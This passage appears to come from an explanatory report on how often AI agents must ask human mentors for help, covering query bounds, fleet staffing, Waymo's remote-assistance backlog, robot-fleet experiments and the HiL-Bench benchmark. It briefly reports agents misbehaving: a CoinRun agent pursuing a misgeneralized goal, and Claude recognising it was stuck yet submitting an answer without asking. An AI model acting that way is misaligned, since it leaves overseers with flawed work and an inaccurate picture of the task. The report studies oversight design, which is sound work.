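| 3 approvals, then 1 refusal | 53.5% | 45.9% | 0.7% | 40% |
| 11 approvals, 1 refusal | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0% |

Two approvals eliminate the 10% hypothesis. The refusal makes the 50% hypothesis more credible for a while, but after 12 answers only the true hypothesis is left and the agent stops asking. At these rates, the agent needs about 28 claims to collect the 12 answers. It handles every later claim alone, approving 90% and refusing 10%.

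At the start, the agent approves with probability 10%, refuses with probability 10% and asks with probability 80%. The mentor refuses a tenth of the claims the agent asks about, so the total chance of a refusal is 18%, or 1.8 times the mentor's own rate. In general, as long as the agent keeps the true hypothesis, the total probability of any action is at most the mentor's own probability of taking it multiplied by 1 plus the chance of asking, so an action the mentor would never take has probability zero.

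The agent keeps the true hypothesis under consideration for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. Here that bound is 97%. In the remaining cases, at most 3%, the agent may be left with only a false hypothesis. It would never discover the error, because it learns only from the mentor's answers and would have stopped asking.

### What a finite sum of cubes implies

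Let θ be the agent's chance of asking at a given step. The theorem on queries limits the sum of θ³ over an endless run:

expected sum of θ³ ≤ S, where S = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

The cube arises because the agent learns only when it asks. The underlying result limits the sum of the squared disagreement between hypotheses, but only over steps at which the mentor answers. The mentor answers at a given step with probability θ, which is the third factor in the cube.

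Hölder's inequality turns this into a limit on the number of queries. The version needed here is that the cube of an average is never larger than the average of the cubes. Over T steps, the average of θ³ is at most S/T, so the average of θ is at most (S/T)^(1/3). Multiplying by T gives:

expected queries ≤ S^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

With T = 1,000,000 and S = 1, the limit is 10,000 queries, or 1% of actions. An agent reaches it by asking with probability 1% at every step, since 0.01 cubed, summed over a million steps, is 1. An agent that was certain to ask at one step would use up the whole sum on that one query. The mentor therefore gets the most queries from an agent whose slight doubt persists throughout the run.

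But S is usually far larger than 1. In the expenses example it is 168 million, which puts the limit at 5.5 million queries in a million actions. The limit doesn't restrict how often the agent can ask until T exceeds S, although the agent needed only 12 queries in the run shown in the table.

The same gap appears in a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses about how the travel agent chooses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation at only about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked at about 4% of the steps that required a choice. If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, S is about 2 × 10^50. The theorem shows that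 queries become rare, but it can't be used to plan how many mentors to hire.

The safety guarantee is also strong only for events the mentor would never cause. It is weak for events the mentor is unlikely to cause, because the factors of 1 + θ multiply over a long run. In the expenses example, for the theorem to guarantee a less than 1% chance of some accident over 1,000,000 actions, the mentor's own chance of causing it would have to be a decimal with about 11 million zeros after the point.

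### Asking only about possible traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gets a much lower limit by assuming more about the mentor. It assumes that the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, meaning a loss of long-run reward that the agent cannot recover. Any action the mentor might take is therefore safe, even if it isn't the best one. It also assumes that in every situation the mentor has at least some minimum chance ε of choosing a best action.

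The agent discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold η. It picks one of the remaining hypotheses at random according to their weights and follows the best plan under it for a while. Before each action, it checks the other remaining hypotheses. If at least one of them implies that the mentor would never take that action, the agent asks.

With the three hypotheses about expense claims, this agent would never ask, because under each one the mentor might either approve or refuse. If the third hypothesis were that the mentor never approves such claims, the agent would ask before approving one. A single approval by the mentor would then refute that hypothesis.

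Each query is expected to reveal an amount of information of order ηε about which hypothesis is true, and with M equally likely hypotheses there is only ln M to learn. The expected number of queries is therefore at most of order ln M/(ηε). Kosoy discounts future rewards instead of fixing a horizon, so T here is the effective length of the run. With the recommended settings, queries grow as T^(1/4) and lost reward as T^(3/4). For T = 1,000,000, leaving out the constants, that is about 32 queries and a loss of 32,000 out of a possible 1,000,000 in reward. Kosoy measures lost reward against following the best policy from the start, not against the mentor.

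With M hypotheses and a discard threshold of η, the agent discards the true hypothesis with probability up to η(M − 1). For three hypotheses and η = 0.03, the risk is up to 6%. A lower threshold reduces the risk but requires more queries. The upper bound on queries also grows roughly as M^1.5, so 100 times as many hypotheses raises it about 1,000-fold. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, situations and actions, and designers have to adjust the agent to the length of the run in advance.

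### Planning for the worst plausible world

Some agents must work in environments that no finite list of situations describes. For these environments, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent with hypotheses about both the world and its mentor. The agent takes the most likely world-models until together they hold a fraction β of the total weight. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

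To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from the posterior, and works out how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor when this reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or when its worst-case estimate is zero. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. If the mentor would earn 0.9 and the agent's worst case is 0.5, the agent asks with probability 20%. If the difference shrinks to 0.02, the probability is 1%.

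The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that is simple enough to compute, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most:

(1 − β) / (prior weight of the "twin" world)

The twin is a world identical to the real one until the event happens, after which every later reward is zero. Until then, both worlds predict the same observations, so the ratio of the twin's weight to the truth's stays constant. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks. Nobody has to describe the catastrophe in advance, or even be able to recognise it. But if the twin's prior weight is one in a million, keeping the risk under 1% requires β to be at least 99.999999%.

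Harmless events have twins too, so an agent this pessimistic won't be the first to send an invoice on a Sunday if that event is simple enough to have a twin of similar weight. It has to wait for the mentor to do it first. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions that earn rewards of 1 and ½, the pessimistic agent learns to prefer the better one, while an imitator keeps choosing at random.

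Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's chance of asking the mentor tends to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. They don't say how quickly either happens.

### Why a limit says little about cost

The same is true of Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat*. Mentee is more likely to ask the more it expects to learn from letting the mentor act. Its chance of asking tends to zero because it starts with a finite amount to learn. With three equally likely hypotheses, it can gain 1.58 bits of information, enough for at most 15 queries with an expected gain of a tenth of a bit each. But if the expected gain keeps shrinking, those bits can be spread over any number of queries.

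The proof shows why the guaranteed fall in Mentee's rate of asking is so slow. Mentee's probability of asking is a sum of parts, one for what it could learn from the mentor over one step, one for two steps, and so on. The proof bounds the sum over time of the first part's square, the second part's cube, and the m-step part's (m + 1)th power. By Hölder's inequality, over T steps these parts add at most about T^(1/2), T^(2/3) and T^(m/(m+1)) queries, respectively. The exponent approaches 1 as m increases, so no fixed exponent below 1 covers every part.

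The table shows how much can depend on the missing speed. In each row, the chance of asking at step t tends to zero.

| Chance of asking at step t | Queries in 1,000,000 actions | Queries in 100,000,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 14 | 19 |
| 1/√t | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 1/ln t | about 79,000 | about 5.8 million |

If each answer takes a minute, the mentor spends 14 minutes answering questions over the first million actions in the first row and more than 1,300 hours in the last. An agent that asks about each of its first billion actions and then stops asking also satisfies the limit.

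Mentee's safety guarantee is weaker than the pessimistic agent's. Its exploration is safe if the mentor is, but it may still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief while pursuing reward. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with permanent traps, it earned more reward than its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked on 6.7% of steps, and its chance of asking declined slowly.

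A newer design does come with a bound on how quickly the agent comes to perform nearly as well as its mentors. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) build an agent that believes very large losses are possible, although its real rewards are never negative. Once it is used to doing well, it expects little gain from trying something new and fears a large loss. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a threshold, and also at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. On all but roughly T^(2/3) of its first T steps, it does nearly as well as the best mentor would from the same position. The agent's own planning also never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has.

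The random calls alone can still take a lot of human time, because each lasts for many steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the agent look roughly 100 steps ahead, a call at around step one million lasts 230 steps. The agent then acts alone for about 100 steps before the next call, so the mentor still chooses about 70% of the actions. At step one trillion, the mentor's share is about 4%.

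Part of the difficulty is that when an agent considers every computable world, its confidence that rewards will never turn bad may grow more slowly than any computable function. Ebtekar and Cohen credit this observation to the earlier work on pessimism. Their proof relies instead on confidence about the near future, which usually comes much sooner.

### Hypotheses or distances

The two methods can differ on whether to ask about the same X-ray. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor refers every spot above some cut-off, and has seen the mentor refer an 8 mm spot. Every remaining hypothesis implies that a 9 mm spot needs a referral, so a Bayesian agent refers it without asking. The distance-based algorithm of Plaut and colleagues asks for help if 9 mm is too far from any referral in its memory. In the earlier X-ray example, that algorithm ignored a 6.1 mm spot without asking, while a Bayesian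 agent would ask as long as cut-offs of 6 and 7 mm both remained plausible.

The imitator's exponent stays at 2/3 however many measurements describe a situation, whereas the distance-based exponent is close to 1 with ten measurements. But the constant in the imitator's limit on queries can be very large. If the mentor's policy takes a 100-bit program to describe and weights halve with each bit, the true hypothesis starts with a weight of about 10^−30. α must be even smaller, so the limit doesn't restrict the number of queries until T exceeds 10^120.

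If half the hypotheses, by weight, confidently predict one answer and half the other, the mentor's reply nearly doubles the true hypothesis's weight. About 100 such replies during training could therefore make up for the 100 bits before the agent is deployed. Training helps less if most hypotheses agree during training and differ only later, when an unprepared agent would also do the most damage.

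Computation is a harder obstacle, because in principle the agent has to update every hypothesis after each new piece of evidence. Mentee's experiment allowed 15^100 possible mentors, which was manageable only because the agent could treat each cell of the grid separately. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only when the set of models is very simple.

These agents can also fail when every hypothesis is wrong. If the mentor in the expenses example really approves 70% of claims, the imitator will almost certainly settle on either 90% or 50% and stop asking, because its hypotheses no longer disagree.

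## From one agent to a growing fleet

An owner deciding how many mentors to hire needs to know how low a sublinear query rate gets while the fleet is in use.

### The guaranteed rate in numbers

The distance-based algorithm of Plaut and colleagues makes about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) queries over T actions, where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Dividing by T gives a query rate of T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows only this leading term, with every constant set to 1.

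| Measurements (n) | Rate over 1 million actions | Rate over 1 trillion actions | Actions needed for a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 10^12 |
| 5 | 32% | 10% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 28% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 93% | 87% | 10^404 |

A fleet of 10,000 agents, each taking 2,000 actions a day, would need 137 years to reach a trillion actions. With ten measurements and a horizon of a million actions, a single agent would ask about 1,070 questions a day, more than two full-time mentors could handle at 480 answers a day each.

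When n is large, the bounds are what Plaut and colleagues call "only barely sublinear", because the queries have to cover an n-dimensional space. Irreversible errors are probably not the cause, since Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 regret bound for agents that can recover from every error has exactly the same exponent. Plaut's regret bound for an agent without a mentor, in *Learning When Not to Learn*, also depends exponentially on n.

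The percentages in the table are upper bounds from a proof, not measurements of a working agent. An agent built exactly as the paper recommends would ask at least this often, because its designers set the number of random queries equal to the bound's leading term. But the proof doesn't show that a safe agent has to ask this often. Another algorithm might need far fewer queries. A situation described by 100 measurements may also vary in only a few independent ways. If so, the number of cases needed to cover the space grows as if n were small.

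Different settings also help when n is small. Suppose the owner accepts a fixed total regret r, such as 1%, instead of requiring it to tend to zero. The formulas behind the bound then allow about 2 × (T/r)^(n/(n+1)) queries, if L and the learning term are both 1. With one measurement and a million actions, that is 20,000 queries for a regret of 1%, compared with about 33,000 queries and a regret of 3% under the recommended settings. With ten measurements, however, the new formula doesn't help until T exceeds about 2 × 10^23, because below that it allows more than one query per action.

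A fleet that works in many different places will tend to face a wider spread of situations than any one of its agents, which can raise the bound on queries. One term in the bound contains the greatest distance between any two situations, raised to the power n. If n is 10 and that distance doubles from 1 to 2, the term grows 1,024-fold, and the bound stays above one query per action until T reaches about 10^33.

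As a remedy, Plaut and colleagues propose giving the agent an initial data set of recorded decisions. The agent they analyze starts with no knowledge and learns only from queries, so it has to query across the whole space. They expect that the data would remove this need and could significantly improve the bounds, but they don't calculate by how much.

By their formulas, about √T random queries would be enough, whatever the value of n, if the records already contained a close enough case wherever the agent needed one. Over a million actions, the agent would ask at most about 2,000 questions. But keeping total regret at 1% would require a relevant record within 0.00001 of each situation. Covering a line of length 1 that closely takes about 100,000 records per action, a square takes 10 billion, and a ten-dimensional space takes 10^50. Records can therefore replace most queries only if the agent's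 situations cluster around those that people have already handled.

### Learning alone and learning together

Plaut and colleagues analyse a single agent, but their bound extends to a fleet by simple arithmetic. Suppose one agent asks T^α questions over T actions. N agents that learn separately then ask N × T^α questions in total. If they pool their learning, so that every agent learns from the answers given to any of them, the fleet learns like one agent that takes NT actions, and asks (NT)^α questions. Pooling therefore divides the number of questions by N^(1−α).

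The next table applies this to 10,000 agents that each take a million actions. At the usual pace, this takes 500 days, and one mentor can give 240,000 answers in that time.

| Measurements (n) | Queries, learning alone | Queries, pooled | Reduction | Mentors needed, alone | Mentors needed, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 million | 32 million | 10 times | 1,300 | 130 |
| 2 | 1 billion | 215 million | 4.6 times | 4,200 | 900 |
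| 5 | 3.2 billion | 1.5 billion | 2.2 times | 13,200 | 6,100 |
| 10 | 5.3 billion | 3.5 billion | 1.5 times | 22,200 | 14,600 |

With ten measurements, even the pooled fleet needs more mentors than it has agents. Pooling saves little here because each answer covers such a small part of the space that other agents seldom meet a situation close enough to use it.

Pooling makes a much bigger difference to safety. With one measurement, the bound on total regret is about 0.03 for each agent that learns alone. Over 10,000 agents, the bounds add up to 316, far too weak to rule out a catastrophe. The bound for the whole pooled fleet is 0.003, because the agents share one limit on mistakes instead of having one each, and their designers choose a stricter distance ε to suit the longer combined horizon. Agents that learn alone could be equally cautious, but they would have to ask even more often. With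 ten measurements, the pooled bound is 0.35, still too high for most dangerous work.

All this assumes that the agents share a mentor policy. Suppose one hospital refers every spot of 6 mm or more and another refers only those of 8 mm or more. If their agents pool answers about a 7 mm spot without recording which hospital each answer came from, the answers will contradict each other and no single cut-off will fit them. Recording the hospital removes the contradiction, but then neither hospital's agents can use the other's answers about such spots.

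### Agents that act at the same moment

The calculation treats the fleet as a single agent that handles situations from different machines one after another. The theorems on avoiding catastrophe permit this. In the earlier paper by Plaut and colleagues, each situation may depend on everything that happened before, and the risks may change from step to step, so successive situations can come from different machines. The later paper's theorem on catastrophe is equally general.

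The theorem on reward is narrower because it covers only one Markov decision process, where the next situation depends on the present one and the action taken. If agents take turns, the next situation comes from a different agent and does not depend on the previous one in this way. Combining all the agents' situations into one would restore the dependence, but with 10,000 agents and one measurement each, the combined situation would have 10,000 measurements. The exponent in the bound would then be 20,001/20,002, which would allow a query for practically every action.

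Neither theorem covers agents that act simultaneously, because in both papers the agent gets the mentor's answer before it faces the next situation. If 1,000 agents meet the same unfamiliar situation in the same second, none of them can use another's answer, so all 1,000 ask. They can also all make the same mistake before the first correction arrives. In the worst case, the limit on mistakes is multiplied by the number of agents, as if they had learned separately. Designers could make agents wait when the mentor is already considering a similar query, but only where waiting is safe.

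The robotaxi company Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They sent so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed, and some waited so long for answers that they added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service in the area.

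In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty at any given time to assist 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If each answer took one minute and requests were spread evenly, they could answer 1.4 questions per car per hour. But if 300 cars asked at once, the last ones would wait about four minutes before anyone looked at their requests. The actual query rate is not public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions, including Waymo, disclosed how often its remote assistants step in.

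After the power cut, Waymo announced that its cars would ask humans for confirmation less often in such conditions. It said the confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and that it was refining them "to match our current scale". It also began sending the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. Sending one fact to the whole fleet can make thousands of questions unnecessary, provided someone knows in advance which fact the cars will need.

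### When the fleet keeps growing

A growing fleet needs a stronger condition than sublinear queries. Plaut and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the condition follows from the exponents.

Let t be the time since the fleet started. With a fixed staff, the total number of answers grows in proportion to t. Suppose the fleet's total number of actions grows as t^g. With pooled learning, the total number of queries then grows as t^(gα), and the mentors can keep up indefinitely only if:

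gα ≤ 1

If gα is exactly 1, the outcome depends on the constants. A fleet of constant size has g = 1, so any α below 1 is eventually low enough. If the company adds the same number of agents every day, both the number of agents and their running time increase, so g = 2 and α must be at most 1/2.

Suppose a company adds ten agents a day, each of which takes 2,000 actions a day. After t days, the fleet has taken about 10,000 × t² actions. The table shows how many queries the fleet makes per day if its total queries equal its total actions raised to the power α.

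| Exponent (α) | Queries on day 100 (1,000 agents) | Queries on day 1,000 (10,000 agents) | Mentors needed on day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 | 100 | 1, part-time |
| 2/3 | 2,900 | 6,200 | 13 |
| 3/4 | 15,000 | 47,000 | 99 |
| 21/22 | 830,000 | 6.7 million | 14,000 |

The exponent 2/3 comes from the limit for the Bayesian imitator, while 3/4 and 21/22 come from the distance-based algorithm with one and ten measurements. In the third row, the query rate falls from 0.75% to 0.24% between day 100 and day 1,000, yet the company needs three times as many mentors. Total queries grow sublinearly in every row, but only in the first can the fleet keep growing at this pace without more staff.

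With a fixed staff and α = 3/4, the number of agents can grow no faster than the cube root of time. A fleet that reached 1,000 agents after one year could have 2,000 after eight years. With α = 21/22, the elapsed time would have to grow about two-million-fold for the fleet to double.

Kosoy's agent, with its exponent of 1/4, would easily meet the condition for steady hiring of agents, but only for a finite list of hypotheses and a mentor who never takes a dangerous action. With one measurement and a fixed total risk, the formulas of Plaut and colleagues allow an exponent of 1/2, which just meets the condition. With two measurements, the exponent rises to 2/3, which is already too high.

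Staffing is harder still if the fleet grows exponentially. If the fleet's total number of actions doubles every year, the number of queries is multiplied by 2^α each year, and the number of mentors must grow by the same factor. That is an increase of 41% a year for α = 1/2, 68% for α = 3/4, and 94% for α = 21/22. After ten years, the fleet would be about 1,000 times as large. Each mentor would then be responsible for 5.7 times as many agents as at the start if α = 3/4, but only 1.4 times as many if α = 21/22.

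A fixed staff can support exponential growth only if the number of queries grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of actions. Each doubling of the fleet's experience then adds the same number of questions. This is possible in simple problems. Suppose agents must refer every spot above an unknown cut-off, spot sizes are evenly distributed between 0 and 10 mm, and the true cut-off is 5 mm. The agents need to ask only about spots between the largest one the mentor has ignored and the smallest one the mentor has referred, and this gap shrinks with every answer. On average, a fleet that pools its answers would ask about 27 questions in its first million actions and 46 in its first 10 billion. It would never make a mistake as long as the mentor follows a cut-off.

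However, companies often add agents to take on new kinds of work. Suppose a company starts a new line of work for every 100 agents it adds, and answers from one line are useless in the others. Ten thousand agents across 100 lines then ask 100 times as many questions as 100 agents in one line. The number of questions grows in proportion to the fleet, even if it grows only logarithmically within each line.

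### Experiments with robot fleets

The closest experiment on allocating attention across a fleet is *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which simulated 100 robots that shared one policy and ten supervisors. It covered three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking, and a robot hand turning a cube. At each step, software ranked the robots by how much they needed help and assigned the supervisors to those at the top. A supervisor could steer the robot for a while or reset it after a failure such as a fall. The shared policy then learned from what the supervisors had done.

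Hoque and colleagues measured success by the return on human effort. With R supervisors and N robots, this is:

return on human effort = (R/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

Their new method gave priority to robots that had failed, then to those that were uncertain, then to those at risk of failing. Early in a run, however, it left failed robots idle because steering the others taught the policy more. Its return was up to 8.8 times that of the methods they compared it with. The return also rose during the runs, which they take as a sign that the robots were learning when to stop asking.

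The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the number of queries grows with the fleet, because the main simulations always used 100 robots. The ten supervisors could attend to at most 10% of them at any moment. These supervisors were trained programs, so they never tired and could switch between robots instantly. When two people supervised four real robot arms pushing blocks, the new method did only slightly better than the alternatives. One reason may be that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which makes a robot uncertain even though it needs no help.

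Return on human effort is also a poor measure of safety. Suppose 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 5,000 tasks using 200 units of human time. Their return is 0.1 × 5,000/201, or about 2.5. If they complete only 1,000 tasks but do so without help, their return is 0.1 × 1,000/1 = 100. The formula doesn't count failures directly, and Hoque and colleagues report the number of resets separately. In their experiments, a person could always put a failed robot back at the start, so no failure was catastrophic.

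*SOP* (2026), from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, tested pooled learning on real robots. People corrected robots that were restocking shelves, and all the robots learned from every correction. One robot took 173.6 minutes to reach 80% success, two took 126.5 minutes and four took 71.7 minutes. Four robots therefore reached the target 2.4 times as fast as one, but total robot time rose from 174 minutes with one robot to 253 with two and 287 with four. If pooling had worked perfectly, the total would have stayed at 174. If each robot needed the same supervision per minute, four robots used 65% more human time than one. The paper leaves open whether the speed-up continues in much larger fleets.

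*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, suggests that adding more robots may not always help when they learn from human corrections. The researchers trained fleets of different sizes for the same length of time per robot. Larger fleets produced better policies up to a certain size, but beyond it, success stopped improving on two of the harder tasks and fell on a third. Two possible reasons they give are people's limited capacity to watch and intervene, and changes in the collected data.

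They then tried a method in which robots learn by imitating the fleet's own successes, with no further corrections from people. The starting policy packed a phone and its accessories into a box successfully 79.2% of the time. Training with 16 robots raised that to 86.7%, and training with 96 raised it to 98.3%. People controlling the robots remotely succeeded 75% of the time. With just eight robots, however, the method made the policy worse, possibly because they produced too few varied successes to learn from.

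This method works because a badly packed phone does no lasting harm, so the robots can fail and try again. An agent cannot safely do that when a failure could be catastrophic.

An operator marked every attempt as a success or a failure and then reset the scene. In a one-day run, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, or about 24 a minute. A typical attempt lasted about three minutes, so each robot needed a person only occasionally, but the operators' total work still grew in proportion to the number of attempts. All 96 robots stopped for an hour when the operators went to lunch.

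## Can agents tell which moments are worth a question?

When 100 agents share one mentor, they can ask about 24 actions in every 10,000. How much this improves safety depends on which 24 they choose. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, meaning it has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if the agent goes ahead without asking, and no chance if the agent asks first. In five days the agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the mentor can answer 2,400 questions.

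The agents need a warning signal to decide when to ask. The signal's recall is the share of dangerous actions it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. Because harmless actions are so common, a mediocre signal with a recall of, say, 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags about 50,000 actions, only 50 of them dangerous. The mentor has time to check only one flag in 21 and so sees two or three of the dangerous actions. A good signal, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, flags only 2,090 actions, and the mentor can check them all.

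| How the agents choose | Actions flagged | Dangerous actions the mentor sees, out of 100 | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never ask | 0 | 0 | 63.4% |
| At random | 2,400 | 0.24 | 63.3% |
| Mediocre signal | about 50,000 | 2.4 | 62.5% |
| Good signal | 2,090 | 90 | 9.6% |

Asking at random is almost useless here, and the mediocre signal is hardly better. With 20 more mentors to answer every flag from the mediocre signal, the chance of catastrophe would still be 39%, four times the chance with the good signal and one mentor.

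Even with the good signal, only one question in 23 concerns a dangerous action, so the mentor has to stay alert while answering many harmless questions. If the mentor stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous actions they were asked about, as Anthropic's testers did, they would prevent 12 of the 100 dangerous actions instead of 90.

### A coin in the wrong place

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several real signals for when an agent should ask for help. The tests used CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over gaps, avoids monsters and collects a coin. The researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent learned to run to the right-hand wall, which earned just as much reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it, still skilfully avoiding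 the monsters. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training.

The mentor was a second agent, which the researchers had trained on levels with the coin in random places. At each step, the first agent either chose its own action or asked the mentor and followed its answer. A coin earned 10 points and any other outcome earned 0. For each signal, the researchers varied the threshold for asking and plotted the average reward over 1,000 levels against the share of steps on which the agent asked. One signal is better than another if the agent earns more with it while asking equally often.

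Five signals used the probabilities the agent assigned to its possible actions. With one, for example, the agent asked whenever its most likely action had a low probability. All five did better than never asking, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached the coin, the one thing that had changed since training.

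The researchers then tried Deep-SVDD, a detector that learns what normal inputs look like and scores how unusual a new one is. It did better than the five simpler signals, especially when it was given the agent's internal representation of the game instead of the screen image. But it only matched an agent that asked at random with a fixed probability at every step. Trinh and colleagues suspect random asking did well because some questions came early, before the agent had gone wrong.

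The researchers also trained two asking policies directly on the test levels, which designers usually can't do. Both earned far more than any of the signals, so much better asking was possible. The policy given the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

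The agent's internal representation probably did not include the coin, because the agent had never needed it to earn reward. If so, no signal based on that representation could detect that the coin had moved. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, which assumes exact distances between situations, would fail in the same way if it measured those distances in the agent's representation.

Plaut summarises a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor plays the rest of the level once the agent has asked. The simplest baseline is to hand randomly chosen levels to the mentor from the start. The average return rises linearly from the agent's own score to the mentor's as the share of levels handed over grows. Returns in the experiment ranged from roughly 8.2 to 9.6. If those were the agent's and mentor's scores, handing over half the levels at random would give an average return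 of 8.9, and a signal for when to ask would be worth having only if it did better at the same rate of asking.

The two best methods were simple. One was to ask when the most likely action had a low probability, and the other was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, which had been the random baseline in 2024. More elaborate detectors of unfamiliar situations, including Deep-SVDD, did no better than handing over levels at random.

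Asking with a fixed probability at each step works because the agent is more likely to ask in long levels, and a long level is a sign that it has missed the coin. With a probability of 1% per step, the agent asks in 39% of levels that would take it 50 steps and 99% of those that would take 500. Plaut points out that this helps only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, most of these questions would come too late.

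Results were similar in other games. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that included grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. The penalty for using the expert ranged from nothing to so much that handing over the whole task earned about zero. No method was consistently best, and the methods performed far worse than a policy trained with access to the test conditions.

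### Language models with missing information

Language models have a usable signal of when their answers may be wrong, at least on simple questions. Plaut and two co-authors tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and checked whether each answer was right against the probability the model had assigned to it. In models trained for chat, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, even though the probabilities did not match how often the answers were right. That difference is enough for deciding when to ask a human. For example, if a model gave every right answer 90% and every wrong answer 80%, the percentages would be misleading, but asking whenever the figure fell below 85% would catch every error.

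Longer tasks are harder because the agent has to notice that something is missing. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a post from the data company Scale AI, reports that leading agents solve up to 89% of tasks when they have complete information, but as few as 4% when key details are missing and they must decide when to ask.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) adds three to five "blockers" to each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks. A blocker is a gap that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. One task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Another is a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones. The agent can question a simulated human, a language model that gives the missing detail if the question is about a blocker and otherwise replies that the question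 is irrelevant.

Recall here is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with complete information | Solved when it must ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
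| GPT-5.4 | database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

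The headline drop from 89% to 4% compares different models. GPT-5.3-Codex, the weakest model, averages about 77% across the two kinds of task when it has complete information and about 4% when it must ask.

The scores fall so far partly because a single unresolved blocker fails the task. An agent that independently resolves each blocker 61% of the time would resolve all four blockers in a task in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once 36% of the time. Claude's actual score on database tasks was 39%. Similarly, missing one dangerous moment can be enough to cause a catastrophe, and an agent with 90% recall that meets 20 such moments has a 12% chance of asking about all of them.

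Most blockers become apparent only during the work. When Claude had the task description but could not inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent therefore can't ask all its questions at the start.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom asked and built on wrong assumptions, while Gemini's questions on database tasks were often too broad. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer instead of asking. Anthropic's usage data show that deployed agents ask more often on complex tasks, but that doesn't mean they ask about the right things.

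The benchmark combines precision and recall in a single score, Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asked 50 questions to resolve 80% of the blockers, with a precision of 8%, would score 14.5%. This scoring discourages agents from asking too many questions, but it is a poor measure when danger is rare. The good signal in the worked case has a recall of 90% and a precision of 4.3%, so it would score 8%, even though it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 63% to under 10%.

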